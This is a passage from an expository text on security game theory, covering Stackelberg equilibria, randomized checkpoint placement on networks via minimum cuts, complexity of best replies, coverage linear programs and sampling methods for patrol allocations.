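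If ties instead go against the leader, the solution is called a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, and the example doesn't have one. The leader gets 2.67 at *p* = 2/3 and almost 4.67 just below it, but for any value below 2/3, a slightly higher one is better. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives the fact that a weak equilibrium may not exist as the main reason researchers use the strong version.

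The standard argument is that the leader doesn't need a terrorist to break ties in her favour, since she can give up a tiny part of her payoff to make the desired reply strictly better for the follower. For example, choosing *p* = 0.66 earns her 4.66 without a tie. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that this works for "generic" games, roughly those whose payoffs contain no coincidences.

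One weakness of the reply is that a small shift in the commitment gives the leader only a small margin of safety. At *p* = 0.66 the follower expects 0.68 from *d* and 0.66 from *c*, so a slip that loses him 0.02 loses the leader 2. With a fair coin, the same slip would lose him 0.5. The coin gives the leader 0.17 less than her best payoff, but a much wider margin. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that such exposure is the normal case. In almost all games with randomly drawn payoffs, the best commitment is either a single pure strategy with no harmful tie, or a true mixture at which the follower has another best reply that hurts the leader.

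The other weakness is that the defender in a network may be unable to break the attacker's tie by shifting a little coverage. Suppose a warehouse and a hospital both stand beyond one bridge, the only place for a checkpoint, and the attacker values them equally. He is indifferent between them whatever the police do at the bridge. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he attacks the warehouse, but the police have no way to make him prefer it.

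Guo and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when the attacker's payoffs differ between targets. In their example, one guard protects four targets but can cover them only in certain combinations. In theory, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the defender −1/3, but small changes to that plan achieve −2/3 at best, while an entirely different plan achieves nearly −1/2. They therefore propose the *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*, the plan with the best result that the defender can secure by adjusting the odds slightly, and prove that it always exists. This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result, because a checkpoint that covers several targets at once creates the coincidences that generic games exclude.

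In a zero-sum game, two routes that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so it doesn't matter to the defender which one the attacker takes.

### One target and *k* checkpoints

The simplest network game has one entry point and one target, and a checkpoint stops everyone who uses its edge. A *cut* is a set of edges that includes at least one edge from every route. If the smallest cut has *m* edges and the defender has *k* checkpoints, with *k* at most *m*, the best random plan catches the attacker with probability *k*/*m*.

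The defender's half of the proof uses a smallest cut, which has *m* edges. Each morning the defender puts checkpoints on *k* of them, with every choice of *k* edges equally likely. Each edge of the cut then has a checkpoint with probability *k*/*m*. Every route crosses the cut somewhere, so the attacker meets a checkpoint with probability at least *k*/*m*, even if he knows the odds.

The attacker's half of the argument uses Karl Menger's theorem that a network whose smallest cut has *m* edges also contains *m* routes that share no edge. The attacker picks one of these routes uniformly at random. Each checkpoint can block at most one of them, so *k* checkpoints catch the attacker with probability at most *k*/*m*, wherever the defender places them. Since each player can guarantee this probability, it is the value of the game.

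Imagine a target on an island with four bridges, and enough streets on both sides that the bridges are the smallest cut. The chances of catching the attacker are:

| Checkpoints | Fixed plan that the attacker knows | Random plan whose odds he knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

A fixed plan with fewer than *m* checkpoints catches nobody, because it leaves at least one route open and an attacker who knows the plan will take it. A police force with three checkpoints for four bridges therefore has to move the checkpoints around to catch anyone.

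The choice of streets to randomise over also matters. If the police put one checkpoint on a random street out of 600, an attacker whose route has 20 streets meets it one time in thirty. The same checkpoint on a random one of the four bridges catches him one time in four. The plan has to randomise over a smallest cut, and do so evenly, because the attacker will choose a bridge that is checked less often than the others. If the network has several smallest cuts, the police can use whichever is most convenient.

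If the attacker can also choose where to land, the defender adds an imaginary starting vertex, joins it to every landing place by edges that nobody can guard, and applies the same rule, counting only cuts made of real edges.

For checkpoints at vertices, *m* is the size of the smallest set of vertices, excluding the entry point and the target, such that every route passes through at least one of them. Splitting each vertex in two reduces this to the rule for edges. If all four bridges start from the same roundabout, *m* falls from 4 for edges to 1 for vertices, and a single guard at the roundabout stops every attacker. But if a street runs directly from the entry point to the target, no set of vertices between them blocks every route, and the defender can stop an attacker who takes that street only at one end.

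When the adversary moves goods in bulk, a random plan can beat a fixed one only by a limited factor. Bertsimas and Nasrabadi (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, study an interdictor who removes Γ edges to reduce the traffic. They prove that the best fixed removal leaves at most Γ + 1 times as much traffic as the best random one. Suppose that hundreds of small tracks lead to two bridges. The tracks can together carry ten trucks a day, and either bridge could take all ten. If a bomber always destroys the same bridge, all ten trucks cross the other. If the bomber picks a bridge by coin toss after the trucks have chosen theirs, five get through on average. The fixed plan therefore leaves twice as much traffic, the largest ratio possible when Γ = 1.

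### Paying by the checkpoint

Under the *k*/*m* plan, the defender sets up exactly *k* checkpoints every day. Some defenders instead have a budget that lets them vary the number from day to day. In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) study an interdictor who can block any number of edges and pays for each one, against a sender who pays to move goods.

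Dahan and colleagues proved that, given a coverage probability for each edge and a desired chance of interception for each route, there is a lottery over allocations that achieves both if two conditions hold. First, no route's desired chance may exceed the sum of the coverage probabilities along it. Second, if two routes meet and exchange their remaining parts, the two new routes must have the same total desired chance as the two old ones. With this result, they can compute an equilibrium in *polynomial time*, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network.

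Varying the number of checkpoints from day to day helps the defender in the small network of Jain and colleagues. If she places exactly two each day, she cannot cover each of the three parallel edges with probability 3/5 and the last edge with probability 1/5 without sometimes putting both on one route. If she only has to average two a day, she can avoid this by guarding all three parallel edges on 60% of days, only the last edge on 20%, and nothing on the remaining 20%. This lowers the attacker's expected payoff from 4/9 to 2/5.

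### Checkpoints that sometimes fail

Guards often miss people, and some places are better than others for catching them. Wollmer calculated the chance of stopping an infiltrator at a given place by multiplying several probabilities. If the guard reaches the place in time with probability 0.8, detects the infiltrator with probability 0.9 and wins the fight with probability 0.7, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

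With one inspector, the *k*/*m* rule needs only a change of weights. Let *d*ₑ be the chance that an inspector at edge *e* detects someone who passes, and give each edge the weight 1/*d*ₑ, so that poor inspection sites are heavy. Find the cut with the smallest total weight, and call this total *V*. The inspector should be at each edge *e* of the cut with probability 1/(*d*ₑ × *V*). These probabilities add up to 1, and an evader who crosses at *e* is detected with probability *d*ₑ × 1/(*d*ₑ × *V*) = 1/*V*, wherever he crosses. If every *d*ₑ is 1, then *V* is just *m*. (Wollmer's memorandum prints the placement probability as *p*/*V* in one step, where his derivation requires 1/(*p* × *V*).)

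The evader's half of the proof treats the weights as capacities, so edge *e* can carry at most 1/*d*ₑ units of flow. The largest flow from entry to target then equals *V*, by the same principle as Menger's theorem. The evader splits this flow into routes and picks each with a probability proportional to its flow. He uses edge *e* with probability at most 1/(*d*ₑ × *V*), so the inspector's chance of catching him is at most 1/*V* at any position. Washburn and Wood could therefore solve the game with network-flow methods, without listing the paths.

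Suppose there are three river crossings with detection probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The weights are 2, 2 and 4, so *V* = 8. The inspector spends a quarter of the time at each of the two good crossings and half of it at the bad one, and detects the evader one time in eight. The inspector spends the most time where inspection works worst because otherwise every evader would go there.

The cut with the fewest edges may also be the wrong one to guard. Two mountain passes where an inspector detects 20% of travellers have a total weight of 10, so the inspector succeeds 10% of the time. Three bridges where an inspector detects 90% of travellers have a total weight of 3.33, so the inspector succeeds 30% of the time.

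A second inspector at the river doubles the chance of stopping the attacker to one in four. One inspector always stays at the bad crossing and the other picks one of the good ones at random. With three inspectors, the simple formula fails because it would put one and a half of them at the bad crossing. Wollmer handled this by letting several forces share a location, assuming that each extra force there adds less than the one before. If his method returns 4.25 forces for a location, the commander always puts four there and adds a fifth a quarter of the time. He described the results for several forces as optimal or nearly so.

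### Why secrecy about the odds is worth nothing in a zero-sum game

The island police could announce the odds of their lottery in the newspaper. The attacker would learn that each bridge has a checkpoint one day in four, and he would be caught one time in four. If the police kept the odds secret, he could still pick a bridge by rolling a four-sided die and be caught one time in four.

In every finite zero-sum game, committing to a random plan and playing simultaneously have the same value for the defender. Let *v* be the lowest expected payoff to which the defender can hold an attacker who knows the odds. The defender can hold the attacker to *v* in simultaneous play too, by using the same odds. By von Neumann's theorem, the attacker has a mixed strategy that earns him at least *v* whatever the defender does, so he need not accept less. In the game with one target, the defender's whole gain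 therefore comes from randomising, not from announcing the odds.

### When it pays to let the attacker know

Games on networks stop being zero-sum once each side has costs of its own. Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), for example, model convoys whose sender weighs transport costs against losses, while the adversary weighs the harm done against the cost of attacking. Committing still leaves the defender no worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the attacker breaks ties in her favor. She can commit to the random plan she would have used in the equilibrium, and the attacker's reply is then at least as good for her as it was there. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*.

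The defender can also gain by committing to a random plan. Suppose again that there are two separate roads and one checkpoint, with the north road leading to a warehouse and the south road to a hospital. The attacker values each target at 10, but the police lose only 1 if he reaches the warehouse and 10 if he reaches the hospital.

If both sides choose at once, the police have to guard each road half the time. Otherwise the attacker would always use the less guarded road, and the police would want to move there. But the police will split their time evenly only if a checkpoint is equally useful to them on either road. A checkpoint in the north saves 1 whenever the attacker goes north, and one in the south saves 10 whenever he goes south, so the two are equally useful when he goes north ten times in eleven. The police then lose 10/11 on average, or about 0.91.

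Now suppose the police commit to guarding the south road 60% of the time. The attacker expects 6 in the north and 4 in the south, so he always goes north, and the police lose 0.6 on average. At 51% they would lose only 0.51, but an attacker who watches for only a few weeks could hardly tell 51% from 49%. The police do better than in simultaneous play at any percentage from just over 50% to just under 91%, so they can choose one far enough above 50% for him to notice the difference.

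In that game the defender's odds barely change. Korzhyk and colleagues have another in which they change completely. It has four targets, but two never appeal to the attacker. One can picture the other two as lying beyond the same bridge, so that a checkpoint there covers both:

| | Target 1, bridge guarded | Target 1, unguarded | Target 2, bridge guarded | Target 2, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
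| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The defender strongly prefers that the attacker choose target 1. If she guards the bridge with probability *q*, the attacker expects 5 − 3*q* from target 1 and 4 − *q* from target 2, so he is willing to choose target 1 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. A defender who commits to *q* = 1/2 gets 9.5. In simultaneous play she always guards the bridge, because guarding it gives her 1 more than leaving it open, whichever target the attacker has chosen. The attacker expects this and picks target 2, so she gets −2. Commitment gains her 11.5 because it lets her promise to guard the bridge at most half the time.

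### When the two approaches agree

A police chief who doesn't know whether anyone is watching would like one plan that suits both cases. Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010) studied this problem in a conference paper, which Korzhyk and colleagues later extended. In the games they consider, covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and one guard may cover a whole group of targets, called a *schedule*. They found that every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and any subset of a schedule is also a schedule. For example, a guard who can cover targets 1 and 2 together must also be able to cover just one of them, or neither.

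The proof reduces the game to a zero-sum game by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. This changes the attacker's equilibrium odds but not the defender's. In the game with the warehouse and the hospital, the attacker goes north ten times in eleven, but only half the time in the zero-sum version. The police guard each road half the time in both. So the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, and it doesn't matter which of them she picks. This part holds without the condition on subsets.

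An all-or-nothing interdiction game fits the framework if each route counts as a target, because guarding an edge then covers every route that uses it. Two separate roads satisfy the condition, and so does a road that forks into two, if the police can stand on the stem or on either branch. A road that forks into three does not, since a single checkpoint can cover all three branches or one, but never exactly two. On a real street map, where routes constantly merge and split, the condition will nearly always fail. The US air marshals' tours don't satisfy it either. Korzhyk and colleagues note that marshals could in principle cover only some flights on a tour and fly the rest as ordinary passengers, but they would have to sit through a hijacking on those flights, and the attacker would have to believe that they would.

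Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When guards could only cover fixed groups of two or three targets and the attacker struck one target, the strong Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games. The exceptions disappeared as the number of available groups grew. When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, the two strategies often differed. The first result is encouraging, but the groups were drawn at random, and random draws would rarely produce the pattern found in groups of routes that share a street.

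### What the attacker can see

Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows the probability of each placement but not which one the defender has drawn. If he also sees the day's placement, he takes an open route, and the random plan is no better than the fixed one. This is always the case for placements that stay put, such as concrete barriers. Wong's *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model* describes a defender who reinforces some vertices of a network and an attacker who sees the result before choosing which vertices to knock out.

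If a lookout or an informer gives away the placement on a fraction *q* of days, and *k* is less than *m*, the defender's best chance of catching the attacker falls from *k*/*m* to (1 − *q*) × *k*/*m*. With one checkpoint for four bridges and a leak one day in five, it drops from 25% to 20%. Officers who try to look random can also give information away by avoiding the same bridge two days in a row, since an attacker who saw yesterday's checkpoint can then safely cross there today.

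An attacker who has not observed the *k*/*m* plan does no better against it than one who knows the odds, since every route through the cut carries at least the same risk. He may do worse if he has a habit, because police who know that he always takes the shortest route can wait for him on it.

Outside zero-sum games, an attacker who doesn't observe the defender's plan is more of a problem, because her commitment can't influence him. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model in which the attacker sees the defender's odds with some probability and she doesn't know whether he has. In the game with the bridge, guarding it only half the time lowers her payoff by 0.5 if the attacker isn't watching, and guarding it all the time lowers her payoff by 11.5 if he is. She does better by keeping her commitment to guard it half the time if the chance that he is watching is more than 1 in 24.

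An attacker may also learn as he travels. If the first checkpoint he meets ends his journey, this doesn't help him, because he can learn only that he hasn't been stopped yet, and he could have planned his whole route for that case. Learning helps him a great deal if he can look ahead. For example, if all four bridges were visible from one square, he could see which had the checkpoint and take another.

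If the penalty is a fine, the traveller carries on after meeting an inspector and can change route, as in Correa and colleagues' model. If there is only one inspector, he then knows that the rest of the trip is safe, while passing a section without a fine raises the chance that the inspector is further on. Fixing the route in advance still costs him at most a third more than changing it along the way. Correa and colleagues proved this limit for independent inspections, but their argument also works without independence.

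### When nobody coordinates

Sometimes a route has several defenders. Countries along a smuggling route, for example, each guard their own border, and each cares mainly about goods meant for it. In *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023) study a model by Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta in which every vertex except the attacker's is a separate player. Vertex *j* chooses the probability *x*ⱼ of stopping an attack that reaches it, and a higher probability costs more. It suffers a loss only if an attack targeting it succeeds. The attacker chooses a target and a route, and all players move at the same time.

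When each vertex has its own defender, a defender whose vertex lies on the way to another's protects too little, because it gains nothing from the protection it gives the other vertex. Suppose the attacker can reach vertex 2 only through vertex 1. The attacker values vertex 1 at 0.5 and vertex 2 at 1, each defender loses 1 if an attack on its vertex succeeds, and protection at level *x* costs *x*²/2. In equilibrium, the protection level is about 0.29 at vertex 1 and 0.5 at vertex 2. The attacker targets vertex 2 about 71% of the time and has an expected payoff of about 0.35. The defenders' combined expected loss, including the cost of protection, is 0.625.

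A single authority that cared about both would shift protection forward. With protection levels of 0.6 and 0.4, the total loss is 0.5 and the attacker's expected payoff is 0.24. The improvement comes from coordination, not commitment, because an authority that moved at the same time as the attacker would have the same total loss.

In equilibrium, vertex 2's protection level is 1 minus the ratio of vertex 1's value to vertex 2's value for the attacker, which leaves him indifferent between stopping at vertex 1 and going on. This level doesn't depend on the loss from an attack at vertex 2 or on the cost of protection. The same formula holds for any target that the attacker reaches through another one he also attacks. If vertex 2 were worth only slightly more to him than vertex 1, it would need hardly any protection of its own.

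The difficult part of solving such a game is finding which vertices the attacker might attack. He never attacks a vertex that he can reach only through a more valuable one, because he would rather attack the more valuable one. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński remove such vertices step by step until the attacker can reach each remaining vertex by a path along which the values increase. Their algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of vertices, which settled a question that Bloch and colleagues had left open.

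## Why these games are hard to solve, and when they are not

When there is one target, the defender needs a smallest cut, which a computer can find almost instantly even on a large map. A smallest cut is not enough if the targets differ in value, and the linear program from the Mumbai game has an unknown for every allocation and an inequality for every route. The program's size does not prove that the game is hard, because another method might avoid listing the strategies, as the methods of Wollmer and of Washburn and Wood did. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time they need, gives a more exact account.

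### What NP-hard means

Suppose a city wants to know whether five fire stations can reach all its districts within ten minutes. If someone names five sites, checking whether they are enough is easy, but finding them may mean trying a huge number of combinations. Problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time form the class *NP*. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that no NP-hard problem has one.

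To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually gives a *reduction*, which translates every instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new problem. Anyone who could always solve the new problem quickly could then also solve the old one quickly. This result is about the worst case, so the game on a particular city's map may still be easy to solve.

### The defender's best reply

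Jain and colleagues asked how hard it is for one player to find the best pure strategy when the other player's mixed strategy is fixed. For the defender, this means placing *k* checkpoints to minimize the average loss when the attacker chooses among certain routes with known probabilities.

Jain and colleagues reduced the *set cover* problem to this one. In set cover, the general form of the fire station problem, each site reaches certain districts, and the task is to decide whether *k* of the sites can reach all the districts. In the version they used, every district has a small site that reaches only that district.

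The network has three vertices: an entry point *s*, a middle vertex *v* and a target *t*. Each district has its own edge from *s* to *v* and its own edge from *v* to *t*. Each site that reaches two or more districts has a loop, an edge that leaves *v* and returns to it. The attacker's mixed strategy has one route for each district, which takes the district's edge to *v*, goes round the loop of every site that reaches the district, and then takes the district's edge to *t*.

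A checkpoint on a site's loop stops the routes of all the districts the site reaches. A checkpoint on a district's own edge stops only that district's route, just as if it were on the loop of a site that reaches only that district. So *k* checkpoints can stop every route exactly when *k* stations can reach every district. In the paper's example, one site reaches districts 1 and 2 and another reaches districts 1 and 3, so checkpoints on these two sites' loops stop all three routes.

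The proof does not depend on the loops, which make the routes look odd. A row of forks, one for each site, can replace them. At each fork, a route takes the site's street if the site reaches the route's district, and a private bypass otherwise. No route then visits a vertex twice.

How hard these games are to solve depends heavily on the number of checkpoints, *k*. Two checkpoints on the 600 streets of southern Mumbai allow only 179,700 allocations, so a computer can try them all. The hardness proof concerns cases where *k* grows with the network.

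### The attacker's best reply

The attacker's problem resembles a search for the shortest path, with risk in place of distance, but it is harder because the risk a street adds depends on the streets he has already used. If his route crosses one street that an allocation covers, crossing a second one adds no further risk from that allocation.

For this problem, Jain and colleagues used *3-SAT*, a puzzle about logical formulas. A formula consists of several clauses, each with three alternatives, and an alternative is a variable or its negation. The question is whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true alternative. Their example has two clauses and four variables:

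(*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or not *x*₃) and (*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₄).

The network is a row of vertices, with parallel edges between neighbours. The attacker first crosses one step for each clause, with three edges labelled by the clause's three alternatives. He then crosses one step for each variable, with one edge labelled "*x*" and the other "not *x*". A route therefore picks an alternative from every clause and a value for every variable.

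The defender's mixed strategy has one allocation for each variable and one for each negation, all equally likely. Each allocation guards every edge labelled with its variable or negation. The example has eight allocations, each with probability 1/8. At the steps for the variables, the attacker must use an edge labelled *x* or "not *x*" for each of the four variables, so at least four of the eight allocations stop him. His risk is exactly 1/2 if he never uses both a variable and its negation, and higher if he does.

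A route that takes *x*₁ in both clauses and then makes all four variables true has a risk of 4/8, while one that takes "not *x*₂" in one clause and *x*₂ in the other has a risk of at least 5/8. A route with risk 1/2 exists exactly when the formula has a solution, because the labels on such a route never contradict each other and include one alternative from each clause. A method that always found the attacker's best route quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

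In this case the difficulty comes from the number of allocations in the defender's lottery. If there are only ten, the attacker can go through all 1,024 groups of allocations. For each group, he deletes the streets that its allocations cover and checks whether any route is left. Each check is fast even on a large map, but every extra allocation doubles the number of checks.

### Hard replies and easy equilibria

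Both proofs use networks with one entry point and one target, and for these the minimum cut quickly gives an equilibrium. In the network for the logical formula, the two edges of any variable form a minimum cut. A single checkpoint placed on one of them at random, with equal probability, stops the attacker half the time. When the formula has a solution, the defender's complicated lottery can do no better, even though some of its allocations guard three edges.

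The attacker's strategy in the fire station network is also poor, because every loop he takes exposes him to another possible checkpoint. In equilibrium he skips the loops and picks a district at random, and the defender can reply by guarding any *k* of the edges from *s* to *v*. Neither player has any reason to use the strategies that make the best reply hard to find.

The theorems therefore leave open how hard it is to find an equilibrium of the Mumbai game when targets differ in value. Černý and colleagues, citing work by Haifeng Xu, note that in some classes of games best replies are hard to compute and equilibria are easy, while in others the reverse is true. The difficulty of computing best replies still matters in practice, because many algorithms compute replies to a series of provisional strategies, and some of those replies may be hard to find.

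If the defender moves as well, finding the equilibrium itself can be NP-hard. Černý and colleagues prove this for layered graph games with all-or-nothing payoffs by adapting an argument of Zhang and colleagues about criminals escaping by road. The defender's patrol passes through one vertex for each variable of a 3-SAT formula and chooses "true" or "false" there. The attacker picks a clause and follows its path. Under the interdiction function, two moves are close if the defender's choice makes a literal in the attacker's clause true.

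If the formula has a solution, the defender can follow it every day and stop every attack, so the value of the game is 0. Conversely, if the value is 0, every patrol the defender ever uses must stop every attack, since otherwise the attacker would sometimes get through. Each of these patrols is then a solution of the formula. Deciding whether the value is 0 therefore requires solving 3-SAT.

The attacker in this proof has only one path per clause, so the difficulty comes from the defender's many patrols. It also depends on an interdiction function designed to represent a logical formula, which real streets would be unlikely to produce.

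### Adding up coverage

Tsai and colleagues avoided allocations and routes altogether by working with coverage probabilities. Their linear program has an unknown *x*ₑ for each street *e*, its coverage probability, and an unknown *d*ᵤ for each intersection *u*, the estimated chance of stopping an attacker who takes the safest route there. With *L* as the defender's expected loss and *k* checkpoints, the program in its equivalent loss form is to make *L* as small as possible, subject to:

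- *d* = 0 at every entry point;
- *d*ᵥ ≤ *d*ᵤ + *x*ₑ for every street *e* that leads from *u* to *v*;
- *L* ≥ *T* × (1 − *d*ₜ) for every target *t* with value *T*;
- the *x*ₑ add up to at most *k*, and every *x*ₑ and *d*ᵤ lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition applies to every street on a route, so the estimate for the target cannot exceed the sum of the coverage probabilities along that route. For southern Mumbai, the program has about 850 unknowns, while there are about 1.5 × 10²¹ ways to place ten checkpoints.

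Tsai and colleagues proved that the estimate *L* is at most the loss under the best real plan. The coverage probabilities of any real lottery satisfy all the conditions, because the chance of stopping an attacker on a route is at most the sum of the coverage along it. Even when no lottery achieves *L*, the defender can compare other plans with it, knowing that no plan can do better. With one checkpoint, *L* is exact.

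*Urban Security* (2010), from the same group, combined such a linear program with two methods for turning its solution into allocations, and proved the methods correct under certain assumptions. Jain and colleagues call the resulting program RANGER.

### From coverage to allocations

The police need a list of streets for their checkpoints each morning. The simplest method, which Tsai and colleagues analysed, places each of the *k* checkpoints independently, on street *e* with probability *x*ₑ/*k*, so two checkpoints may land on the same street.

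*Comb sampling*, which Jain and colleagues used in their tests, avoids this. The defender lays the coverage probabilities end to end along a line, so that a street with coverage 0.6 takes up a length of 0.6. The defender then picks a random point between 0 and 1 and puts checkpoints on the streets at that point and at every whole unit after it, like the teeth of a comb. If the coverage adds up to *k*, this places exactly *k* checkpoints every day and gives every street the right coverage. But the method does not account for which streets lie on the same route.

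The effect is visible in the network with three parallel edges to a target worth 1 and one further edge to a target worth 2. With two checkpoints, the linear program gives each parallel edge a coverage of 3/5 and the last edge 1/5. The attacker's best payoff depends on how the defender draws the allocations:

| Defender's lottery | Chance of stopping an attack on the farther target | Attacker's payoff there |
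|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the linear program | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Best lottery with this coverage | 0.733 | 0.533 |
| Separate draw for each checkpoint | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Comb sampling, with the last edge at the end of the line | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Best lottery of all | 0.778 | 0.444 |

The best lottery with this coverage treats the parallel edges alike, using each pair of them with probability 4/15 and each combination of a parallel edge and the last edge with probability 1/15. It stops an attack on the farther target with probability 11/15, so the attack succeeds with probability 4/15 and the attacker expects 2 × 4/15 = 8/15.

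Comb sampling does much worse here, because whenever the last edge has a checkpoint, the other checkpoint is on the second parallel edge. An attacker who takes that edge meets both checkpoints on the same days, so they stop him only three times in five. His payoff is then 2 × 2/5 = 4/5, which explains why Jain and colleagues give the defender's loss as "at least 4/5". With this coverage, the loss can range from 8/15 to 4/5.

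### How large the error can become

Tsai and colleagues already knew about this network and were not concerned by it. They measured the value remaining after the attack, which is the targets' total value of 3 minus the expected loss. The linear program gave 2.60, and the best plan achieves 2.556.

The gap widens when the farther target is worth *H* instead of 2. Write *a* for the coverage of each parallel edge and *b* for that of the last edge. The linear program makes the two targets equally attractive and uses up both checkpoints:

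- 1 − *a* = *H* × (1 − *a* − *b*)
- 3*a* + *b* = 2

The solution is *a* = (*H* + 1)/(2*H* + 1) and *b* = (*H* − 1)/(2*H* + 1). By the same argument as for *H* = 2, an attacker who picks a parallel edge at random and continues to the farther target expects at least *H* × (1 − *b*)/3. The best real plan makes both targets equally attractive under the true probabilities and limits the attacker to 2*H*/(3(*H* + 1)).

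| *H* | Loss estimated by the linear program | Smallest real loss with its coverage | Loss under the best plan | Real loss divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 16.9 | 0.66 | 25.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 166.9 | 0.67 | 250.6 |

As *H* grows, both *a* and *b* approach 1/2, so the sum along a route to the farther target approaches 1. That sum would be the chance of stopping the attacker if the parallel edge and the last edge were never guarded on the same day, but two checkpoints cannot meet that condition for all three parallel edges at once. The attacker therefore gets through more than one time in six, however much the target is worth, while the loss under the best plan stays below 2/3. The loss here is (*H* + 1)(*H* + 2)/(4*H* + 2) times the loss under the best plan. This ratio is always more than *H*/4 and has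 no upper limit.

This is consistent with a guarantee that Tsai and colleagues proved, because a plan can keep most of the total value and still lose many times more than it needs to. They showed that if the defender draws each of the *k* checkpoints separately, the expected remaining value is at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ times the best possible, which is 75% for two checkpoints and never below 63%. For *H* = 100, the targets are worth 101 together, and the best plan keeps about 100.3 of this. Three quarters of 100.3 is about 75.3, so a loss of about 25.7 is within the guarantee. The separate draws actually lose 25.2, about 38 times as much as the best plan. The guarantee is also weaker in a city with many valuable buildings that the attacker would never choose, because their value counts in the total.

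### When the number of checkpoints can vary

Adding up coverage is exact if the defender only has to stay within the budget on average. Dahan and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for networks without cycles. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (Matuschke, 2022) extended it to networks with cycles, such as street maps, and gave a simple rule for sampling the allocations.

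Take the coverage probabilities *x*ₑ as the lengths of the streets, and let *d*ᵤ be the shortest distance from an entry point to intersection *u*. Each morning, draw one random number τ between 0 and 1. Put a checkpoint on a street from *u* to *v* if τ is at least *d*ᵤ but less than *d*ᵤ + *x*ₑ. (If this interval would extend beyond 1, Matuschke shifts it back so that it ends at 1.)

This works because every route to a target at distance *d*ₜ has a checkpoint whenever τ is less than *d*ₜ. The route starts at distance 0, which is at most τ, and ends at distance *d*ₜ, which is above τ, so it must use a street from an intersection *u* with *d*ᵤ ≤ τ to an intersection *v* with *d*ᵥ > τ. That street has a checkpoint because *d*ᵥ is at most *d*ᵤ + *x*ₑ. The defender therefore stops the attacker with probability at least *d*ₜ (or 1, if *d*ₜ is larger than 1), as the linear program requires.

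In the network with parallel edges, each parallel edge has the interval from 0 to 0.6 and the last edge has the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. These intervals reproduce the earlier plan that averages two checkpoints a day, and its loss of 2/5 equals the linear program's estimate. The plan needs three checkpoints on most days and none on some, so a force with exactly two officers cannot use it.

Matuschke also used the result to study deterrence. Suppose a smuggler earns 10 from a trip, pays 1 for each street he uses, and loses 20 if caught. A route of *n* streets stops being worthwhile once the chance of interception reaches (10 − *n*)/20, which is 0.3 for a route of four streets and 0.1 for one of eight. A linear program over the coverage probabilities finds the cheapest plan that deters every trip, and the rule with τ turns that plan into daily allocations. *Decomposing Probability Marginals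 Beyond Affine Requirements* (2023) solves deterrence games with a wider range of requirements and applies the same mathematics to the random selection of committees.

An attack may require a certain combination of devices rather than a route. Matuschke showed that adding coverage works for all requirements of the form "1 minus a sum of weights along the attack" exactly when the family of attacks has the *weak max-flow/min-cut property*, a generalisation of the equality between largest flow and smallest cut in a network. In other families, even deciding whether some lottery fits the given coverage and requirements can be NP-hard. However, there is always an approximation that stops each attack with at least 63% of the required probability.

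### Patrols on lines and trees

A guard who walks a beat covers several places in one shift. Letchford and Conitzer (2013), in *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*, studied such patrols on networks where the attacker simply appears at one vertex and does not travel. The defender's unknowns are the probabilities of assigning each guard to each patrol. The answer depends on the shape of the network, on where patrols may start, and on whether the guards are interchangeable. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, gives these results:

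| Network | Permitted patrols | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different permitted patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Any stretch | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Tree | Paths that start at the root | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | Paths that pass through the root | Open | NP-hard |
| Tree | Any path | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any | Paths that start at the root | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A long railway is an example of a line. Suppose it has stations A, B, C and D, two inspectors, and patrols of one or two neighbouring stations. To deter an attack, the operator needs coverage of 0.6 at A, 0.9 at B, 0.8 at C and 0.6 at D. Working from left to right, the method gives the first station that still needs coverage a patrol that extends as far right as possible, with just enough probability to meet the need. This yields A–B with probability 0.6, B–C with 0.3, C–D with 0.5 and D alone with 0.1.

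The operator then lays these patrols end to end, as in comb sampling, and gives the part of the line up to 1 to one inspector and the rest to the other. One random number settles both assignments:

| Random number | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A–B | C–D |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | A–B | D |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | A–B | free |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | B–C | free |
| 0.9 to 1 | C–D | free |

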